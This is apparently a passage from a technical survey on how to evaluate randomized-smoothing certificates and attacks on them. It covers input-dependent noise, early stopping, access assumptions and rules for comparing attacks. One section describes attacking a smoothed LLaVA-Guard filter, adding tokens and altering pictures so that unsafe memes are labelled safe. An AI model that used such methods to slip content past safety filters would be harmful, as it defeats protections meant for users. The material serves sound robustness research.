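*Intriguing Properties of Input-dependent Randomized Smoothing* (Súkeník, Kuvshinov and Günnemann, 2021) gives a two-dimensional example in which the base classifier returns "inside" for points less than 1 from the origin and "outside" for all others. At the point (50, 0), the certified radius keeps growing as σ rises, and is already about 92 at σ = 25. At the origin, an optimisation that starts at σ = 0.25 settles on a smaller σ, and the label is "inside". The origin is only 50 away from the first point, well within its certified radius, but has a different label. The certificate holds for the classifier with σ = 25, which would label the origin "outside", but the system uses a much smaller σ there.

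#### Remembering earlier inputs

Alfarra and colleagues recognised this problem and added a memory that stores every input with its label and certified region. The system compares each new input with the stored ones. If the new input falls inside a stored region with a different label, it receives the stored label and a radius small enough to stay inside that region. If it falls outside but its own certified region overlaps the stored one, the system shrinks the new radius until the overlap is gone. Inputs with the same label need no correction.

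With this repair, a label can depend on the order of the queries. In the example above, if (50, 0) arrives first, the origin later receives the wrong label, "outside". If the origin arrives first with σ = 0.25, it keeps the label "inside" and a radius of 0.85, and the radius at (50, 0) shrinks to 49.15. An attacker who queries first can therefore influence the answers other people receive.

Súkeník and colleagues also point out that the guarantee holds only for one memory, so two phones running the same model could issue contradictory certificates unless they shared their records. Restarting the system also loses the guarantee. They further object that the memory would prevent contradictions whatever formula produced the radii. For example, one could give each of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test pictures a radius of 4 or 5 without any regions overlapping.

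The main practical evidence for the repair is weaker against an attacker. Alfarra and colleagues report that they never found two overlapping regions with different labels, but ordinary test pictures are far apart, whereas an attacker would deliberately submit pictures close to one another.

#### How much σ can vary

Súkeník and colleagues also worked out that σ can change only slightly between two pictures if the certificate relies only on pA and the two noise levels, because in high dimensions σ can be inferred from the length of the noise. For a CIFAR-10 picture, noise with σ = 0.5 almost always has a length between 27 and 29, while noise with σ = 0.45 usually has a length close to 25. A base classifier could use this difference to change its answer even if the picture stayed the same, and the theorem has to hold for such a classifier.

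If σ₀ is the noise level at the certified picture and σ₁ a lower one at the perturbed picture, certification is impossible when

log(σ₁²/σ₀²) + 1 − σ₁²/σ₀² < 2 log(1 − pA)/N,

where N is the number of pixel values. The smallest permitted values of σ₁/σ₀ are:

| Pictures | pA = 0.9 | pA = 0.99 | pA = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.946 | 0.924 | 0.908 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.973 | 0.961 | 0.953 |
| ImageNet | 0.997 | 0.995 | 0.994 |

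These are necessary conditions, and certifying a useful distance requires the two levels to be closer still.

Their own method limits how quickly σ can change. If log σ changes by at most r per unit of distance, σ at a distance a from an input with noise level σ₀ lies between σ₀e^(−ra) and σ₀e^(ra). The certified radius is the largest distance at which even these two extremes can't change the label. With r = 0.01, moving an image a distance of 1 changes σ by at most about 1%. On CIFAR-10 and MNIST, the method did better than constant noise at low noise levels but generally worse at σ = 0.5, and numerical problems prevented its use on ImageNet.

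*Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) offers a less restrictive solution. A second smoothed classifier chooses σ from a short list, and CERTIFY gives this choice its own radius, Rσ. The ordinary classifier then uses the chosen σ and returns a radius Rc for the label. The final radius is the smaller of the two. Within it every picture gets the same σ, so the limits on differing noise levels don't apply. The two error rates add up, so giving each certification α/2 keeps the total at α. Halving α lowers the largest radius at σ = 0.5 and 100,000 copies by only about 0.01.

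The method needs no memory, and the order of queries doesn't matter. It takes about 60% more computing time than ordinary smoothing. On CIFAR-10, Sun and colleagues report relative gains in certified accuracy over earlier variable-noise methods of 15.6% at a radius of 0.5 and 20.0% at 0.75.

An attacker who influences σ through the picture is using ordinary control of the test input, not tampering with the system. Researchers therefore need to recalculate σ for every perturbed picture. If they keep the value from the original picture, they test a classifier that the operator doesn't run and may miss the attack. A white-box attacker should also know the rule that chooses σ. If the classifier keeps a memory of earlier queries, the attacker should be allowed to submit such queries if outsiders can do so in practice, since this too only involves sending pictures to a system that accepts them.

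### Samples that stop early

If an operator stops sampling early in clear cases, the number of noisy copies also depends on the input. But the Clopper–Pearson bound requires a sample size fixed in advance. An operator who checks the votes repeatedly and stops at the first result that allows a certificate has several chances to issue a false one by luck. With four checks at α = 0.001 each, that risk could reach 0.4%. Voráček stresses that one full test at α uses up the permitted error, so the operator can't simply draw more copies and test again.

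Horváth, Müller and colleagues (2021), in *Boosting Randomized Smoothing with Variance Reduced Classifiers*, certify a preset radius in a limited number of stages. Each stage draws fresh noisy copies of the input, then certifies the radius, gives up or moves on to a larger sample. In the version Voráček tested, the four stages used 100, 1,000, 10,000 and 120,000 copies. Each stage is allowed an error probability of α/4, which keeps the total within α.

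Voráček's own methods let the operator stop sampling at any time. They use confidence sequences, which give a new interval for pA as the votes come in. With probability at least 1 − α, all the intervals contain the true value. One version updates its interval after 2, 4, 8, 16 copies and so on. It allows an error probability of α/(k(k + 1)) at 2ᵏ copies, and these amounts never add up to more than α, however long the sampling lasts.

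The other version imagines a gambler for each possible value of pA. The gambler starts with one coin and bets on every vote, at odds that would be fair if that value were correct. In a fair game, the chance of ever reaching 1/α coins is at most α. So at α = 0.001, the method can rule out a value of pA once its gambler has 1,000 coins.

Deciding whether CIFAR-10 images were certifiable at a radius of 0.5 took an average of 531 copies with the betting method, 635 with the doubling method and 1,976 with the staged method.

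An attacker's picture can still affect when the sampling stops, but with these methods this doesn't raise the error rate above α. A white-box attacker should know the stopping rule, but changing it on the operator's system would be tampering. The draws still have to be fresh. If the attacker knows them, early stopping makes the search easier, because only the first few hundred votes have to be misleading.

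## How access assumptions decide whether a comparison is fair

Researchers attack certified classifiers to answer four different questions:

- How tight is the certificate, meaning how close does R come to the distance at which the label first changes?
- How hard would it be to fool a particular deployed service?
- Which of two attacks is better?
- Which of two defences is better?

The right amount of access depends on the question.

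### Measuring tightness

The certified radius R gives a lower bound on r*, the distance from x to the nearest label change, and any input x′ with a different label gives an upper bound:

R ≤ r* ≤ ‖x′ − x‖.

The second inequality holds no matter how the attacker found x′. If R is 0.64 and an attack changes the label at 0.90, then r* lies between the two. An attacker with more access might find a label change at 0.75 and narrow the range, so a test of tightness should give the attacker any access that helps the search.

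The attacker's access doesn't include changing the classifier. A label change found at σ = 0.25 gives no bound for the same network at σ = 0.5. The new label must also be the one the ideal smoothed classifier gives, so the researcher should check the perturbed input x′ using many fresh noisy copies of it.

A wide gap between the certified radius R and the shortest successful attack can arise because too few noisy copies were used for certification, because the theorem assumes the worst case about the base classifier, or because the attack is weak. Drawing more copies removes the first cause, but the other two are hard to tell apart. *Et Tu Certifications* found that, on two of three datasets, perturbations were slightly longer relative to the certified radius at higher noise levels, and suggests that the certificates become less tight. But more noise also makes gradients harder to estimate,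 so a weaker attack could explain the same result.

### Services, attacks and defences

A test of a deployed service should give the attacker only the access an outsider could realistically get, which may be just labels and a limited number of queries. It should also include the rest of the system. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) argues that AutoAttack, the standard collection of attacks, is unrealistically strong at its usual limit of 8/255 per pixel value. According to the paper, simple detection algorithms catch nearly all of the altered images, so the attacks would rarely succeed in practice. This detection result is relevant to a service with a detector, but not to whether the classifier's label is stable. Even for the service, the evidence is incomplete, because AutoAttack doesn't try to evade detectors, whereas a real attacker could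 try to fool the detector and the classifier together.

A researcher comparing two attacks should test both on the same classifier with the same access. If the study instead measures how much some kind of access helps an attacker, the researcher should run one attack twice, with and without that access, and change nothing else.

Comparing defences is harder, because an attack that works well on one may work badly on the other. Researchers need to test each defence with the strongest attack they can design against it. Certified accuracy is a guaranteed minimum, so it can settle which defence is more robust, as it did when Salman and colleagues compared their classifiers with older ones. Suppose defence A is certified as correct on 50% of pictures at some distance, and 70% remain correct under attack at that distance, while the figures for defence B are 40% and 60%. A's true robust accuracy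 lies between 50% and 70% and B's between 40% and 60%, so B could be more robust. If a better attack reduced B to 48%, A would be more robust whatever anyone found later, apart from the small chance of a sampling error.

The table gives the case for and against each kind of access.

| Access | Case for | Case against | Appropriate for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights and gradients | Without them, an attack may fail only because its search is poor | Outsiders may have only an interface | Tightness and both comparisons; a service whose weights are public or could leak |
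| Noise level σ | It is part of the classifier's definition, and outsiders can often guess it | A service may not publish it | All four questions |
| Sample count n | It shows how often a close vote will go wrong | It has no effect on the ideal classifier's boundary | A service; any test scored on the finite-sample classifier |
| Error rate α | It shows how large a majority a label or certificate needs | It has no effect on the ideal classifier's boundary | A service; tests of spoofed certificates or forced abstention |
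| Certificates | Anyone with the weights and σ can compute them | A label-only service doesn't return them | Tightness and both comparisons; a service only if it returns radii |
| Current random draws | Some operators may reuse their noise | Fresh noise doesn't exist until the input arrives | A service that reuses noise |
| Power to change n, σ or the noise source | Insiders and suppliers may have it | The test would no longer be of the original defence | A service, if the test is explicitly about tampering |

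### Rules for comparing attacks

#### Counting the computation

Two attacks with the same number of steps can require very different amounts of computation if one draws more noisy copies at each step. Gao and colleagues therefore measure an attack's strength by k × m, the number of steps times the number of copies per step.

An attack's success also depends on how it divides this total between steps and copies. Gao and colleagues ran targeted attacks on a smoothed ImageNet classifier at σ = 0.5, using 1,000 gradients per picture. The attack succeeded on 40.3% of pictures with 100 steps of 10 copies, and on 34.8% with 1,000 steps of one copy. A fair comparison gives both attacks the same total and lets each divide it in the way that works best.

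The total should count every noisy copy the attacker runs through the model, including those used for certificates, binary searches and abandoned attempts. The Certification Aware Attack computes its gradient and its certificate from the same copies, so those copies count once. Running time is a poor substitute for this count because it also depends on the hardware and the code.

Gao and colleagues acknowledge that white-box attackers don't usually face a limit on computation. The rule of equal computation therefore applies to comparing attacks, but not to testing how tight a certificate is.

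#### Tuning

A complex attack can seem necessary because nobody has tuned the simpler one, as happened with five randomized defences. Earlier researchers had broken them by averaging gradients over 10 to 1,000 random draws per step. Gao and colleagues used a single draw per step, adjusting the number and size of the steps where necessary, and succeeded on at least 96% of pictures against each defence. One defence that had taken 30,000 gradients per picture to break took only 200.

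Each attack should get the same number of trial settings on the same images, and the final test should use different images. *Et Tu Certifications* tuned three attacks but not AutoAttack or DeepFool, so the poor results of those two there are weak evidence against them.

#### Pictures and failures

As in the ImageNet comparison of the Certification Aware Attack with PGD, a median over successes can favour the attack that fails more often. It can even reverse a ranking, as these invented perturbation lengths for ten pictures show, where a dash is a failure:

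| Picture | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack A | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.3 | 1.6 | 1.9 | 2.2 |
| Attack B | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.1 | – | – | – | – |

A is better on every picture, but its median perturbation over successes is longer, at 0.90 compared with 0.75 for B, because B's median excludes the four hardest pictures, where B failed. On the six pictures where both succeeded, the medians are 0.65 for A and 0.75 for B. If we treat a failure as an infinitely long perturbation, they are 0.90 and 1.00. A correctly ranks ahead of B under both corrections.

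The second correction gives no useful number when an attack fails on more than half of the pictures. A researcher can instead report the share of all pictures on which each attack succeeds within a given distance. Within a distance of 1.0, attack A succeeds on six pictures and attack B on five.

Counting how often each attack finds the shortest perturbation can hide failures too. *Et Tu Certifications* reports that its own attack found the shortest perturbation on 84% of ImageNet pictures at σ = 0.5, although the attack succeeded on only 63%. The formula divides by the number of pictures on which every attack succeeded, so failures don't lower an attack's score.

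#### What counts as success

An attacker may want only a different label, a different label that the model certifies, or a spoofed certificate with a large radius, and each goal requires moving the picture a different distance. Near a straight boundary, with σ = 0.5 and α = 0.001, the picture must be about 0.21 past the boundary before CERTIFY typically returns a radius using 100 noisy copies, or about 0.06 past it using 1,000. This extra distance can reverse a close comparison if one attack has to obtain a certificate and the other doesn't.

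The attack in *Et Tu Certifications* needs a wrong label with a certified radius above zero, which the paper calls a confident adversarial example. GhostCert searches for wrong labels with larger radii, and a spoofed radius of 0.5 requires an image at least 0.5 past the decision boundary. Its longer perturbations therefore don't show that it is a worse attack. Researchers should also say how they count abstentions, because an abstention is a success for an attacker who wants to disrupt a service but not for one who wants a particular wrong label.

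### Adaptive evaluation

These rules grew out of work on uncertified defences. An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence it targets. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, broke thirteen published defences whose designers had already tried adaptive attacks. No single strategy would have worked on all thirteen. They conclude that researchers can't automate adaptive attacks and must tune them carefully to each defence.

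*Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020) introduced AutoAttack, an automated test that combines four attacks and counts a picture as broken if any of them succeeds. On 49 models with deterministic defences, AutoAttack almost always gave a better estimate of robustness than the original evaluation had, without being adapted to each defence.

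The paper rightly evaluates randomized defences separately. If each attack's success depends on new noise, the any-of-four rule gives an attacker several chances at a lucky vote, which is the same problem as repeated runs. AutoAttack's "random" mode uses only two attacks and averages their gradients over 20 random draws. *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses* (2022) tested the standard mode with 10 draws on models that transform each picture at random. That mode did much worse than both a simpler averaging attack and the study's own attack, which was designed for the defence.

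*RobustBench* (2020), a public ranking of defences based on AutoAttack, avoids the problem by requiring models to always return the same output for the same input, one of its three entry conditions. The organisers' reason is that uncertified defences that break these conditions often make gradient attacks harder without making the model much more robust. They say they will relax the conditions if a reliable standard test appears. They also accept results from outside adaptive attacks, though these may add little. For one leading model, an additional attack reduced accuracy from 66.58% to 66.56%.

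A researcher can still use AutoAttack as a baseline for a smoothed classifier, but 20 draws may be too few, because SmoothAdv kept improving up to 128 draws on CIFAR-10. The researcher should use more draws and add an attack on the smoothed probabilities. This fits Gao and colleagues' advice to tune standard attacks before inventing complicated ones, because the simplest attack that works reveals the most about a defence's weakness.

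### A filter for text and images

Two papers show how hard these rules are to follow. In *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing*, Delattre, Wu and colleagues (2026) smoothed LLaVA-Guard, which labels a picture and its accompanying text as safe or unsafe. Their main tests used memes whose picture and text are harmless separately but unsafe together. The attacker tries to get these memes labelled "safe", and may change the picture and add tokens (words or parts of words) to the end of the text.

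The smoothed filter adds Gaussian noise to the picture and randomly replaces each added token with probability 0.25. It doesn't take a majority vote. It labels a meme unsafe if the probability of "unsafe" under this noise exceeds a threshold τ of 0.000046, or about one noisy copy in 22,000. When the attacker changes only the picture, the certified radius is

R = σ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(τ)),

where pA is the probability of "unsafe". With σ = 1 and pA = 0.5, this gives 3.9, while a majority vote would give zero. The low threshold makes the radii large, but it also makes false alarms more likely. A filter that labelled everything unsafe would resist this attacker completely, so a fair comparison with another filter has to include the false alarms.

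Delattre and colleagues gave their attacker gradients and the noise distribution. Over 20 rounds, the attack alternates between adjusting the added tokens and adjusting the picture to raise the probability of "safe", which it estimates from 1,000 noisy copies. This is the right kind of access for testing how tight the certificate is, and the attack targets the quantity the certificate concerns.

The test used 20 memes. The "Safe%" score was 74.3% when the attacker stayed within the certified limits, 76.6% with three times the certified picture radius, and 90.2% with four more tokens than the certificate covers. The score is probably the average probability of "safe", although the paper defines it as the share of trials in which that probability exceeds the decision threshold. A share of 20 memes would be a multiple of 5%, and none of these scores is. The paper also argues that the scores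 are far below the 99.995% needed to break a certificate, which makes sense only if they are average probabilities. Under the paper's own definition, the attack would have broken most of the certificates.

An average can't show whether the attack changed the label of any individual meme. If the average is 90%, some memes could be at 100% and others much lower. The researchers also give no score for the memes before the attack, so it's unclear how much of the 74.3% came from the attack rather than the noise.

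A small sample also makes it hard to confirm that an attack has changed the label. If the attack has reduced the probability of "unsafe" to exactly τ, a sample of 1,000 copies will contain no unsafe votes about 95% of the time, but this will also happen 63% of the time if the probability is still ten times τ. Confirming a label change with 99% confidence takes about 100,000 copies without a single unsafe vote. Showing that the label has not changed is much easier, because two unsafe votes in 1,000 copies are enough at the same confidence.

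The test could therefore show that an attack on a particular meme failed, but not that one succeeded. Delattre and colleagues present it as a way to assess tightness, but without a confirmed label change it gives no upper bound on the distance to such a change. They could fix this by classifying 100,000 noisy copies of each promising final input and reporting the votes for each meme separately. At the speed they report for certifying pictures alone, that would take about 26 minutes per meme.

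### An intrusion detector

Li (2026), in *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection*, applies randomized smoothing to language models that classify descriptions of network traffic as normal or as a type of attack. Li adds noise only to the features an attacker directly controls, such as packet sizes, and the certificate covers only changes to those features.

Li's attack test gives the attacker much less access. The attacker uses a surrogate, a different kind of classifier (XGBoost), to create altered traffic, then submits that traffic to the smoothed detector, which votes over 20 noisy copies. Each controllable feature can change by at most 0.05 or 0.15 on a normalised scale. On the CIC-IDS-2018 dataset, the attack succeeded on 8.6% of the traffic records at both limits. On HIKARI-2021, it succeeded on 1.6% at the lower limit and on none at the higher one.

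The HIKARI-2021 result gives reason to doubt the strength of the attack. An attacker allowed to change features by 0.15 can use any change allowed at 0.05, so a good attack should do at least as well with the higher limit. The attack was also weak without smoothing, succeeding only 4% to 19% of the time. The test shows that smoothing helped against this surrogate attack, but not what an attacker could do with gradients, repeated queries or a surrogate more like the detector.

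Li finds that the share of traffic that survived the attack is higher than certified accuracy in every case, by up to 30 points on HIKARI-2021. Li calls this a consistency check and not a proof, for two good reasons. Survival is a share of the records that the detector classified correctly before the attack, while certified accuracy is a share of all records. The attack is also allowed larger changes than the certificate covers, since changing each of 14 features by 0.05 gives an ℓ2 length of 0.19 and the certified accuracy is for a radius of 0.05.

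A rough correction using Li's other figures reduces the gap from the 24 points in Li's table to about 17. On CIC-IDS-2018, the detector that Li attacked classified 79% of records correctly under noise, and 91.4% of those were still classified correctly after the attack at the lower limit, which is 72% of all records. Certified accuracy at a radius of 0.19 was 55%.

Li attributes the large gap to certifying with only 200 noisy copies. But using 1,000 copies raised certified accuracy by only 1.2 points on average, so the weak attack probably explains more of the gap.

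#### A baseline with the wrong training

Li's comparison of defences shows how much equal tuning matters. The rival method adds noise to every feature. In the main comparison, Li tested it on a model that had trained with noise on the controllable features only, and it did very badly. Li then trained a separate model with noise on every feature. The table gives certified accuracy at a radius of 0.05 and σ = 0.25:

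| Traffic data | Language model | Li's method | Rival, mismatched training | Rival, matched training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIC-IDS-2018 | LLaMA3-8B | 76% | 4% | 57% |
| CIC-IDS-2018 | Qwen3-8B | 68% | 22% | 64% |
| HIKARI-2021 | LLaMA3-8B | 82% | 33% | 99% |
| HIKARI-2021 | Qwen3-8B | 100% | 98% | 99% |
| RT-IoT2022 | LLaMA3-8B | 4% | 5% | 67% |
| RT-IoT2022 | Qwen3-8B | 10% | 9% | 60% |

In the first row, Li's lead falls from 72 points to 19. In three of the six rows, the properly trained rival wins. The amount of training matters too. When Li doubled the number of noisy training copies for both methods, Li's method led again on RT-IoT2022, by 18 points with LLaMA3 and 17 with Qwen3.

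Li reports all of this openly and concludes that matching the training noise to the test noise matters more than the choice of features. A second check supports this. Li certified the models trained with noise on every feature, adding noise to either the controllable features or the same number of randomly chosen ones. Average certified accuracy was 70% with the controllable features and 72% with the random ones, though Li advises caution about differences below 4 or 5 points because each model was trained only once. The controllable features are still the sensible choice, since certificates for random features would not protect against the attacker Li has in mind, but the 72-point lead is mostly due to a mistake in the rival's training.
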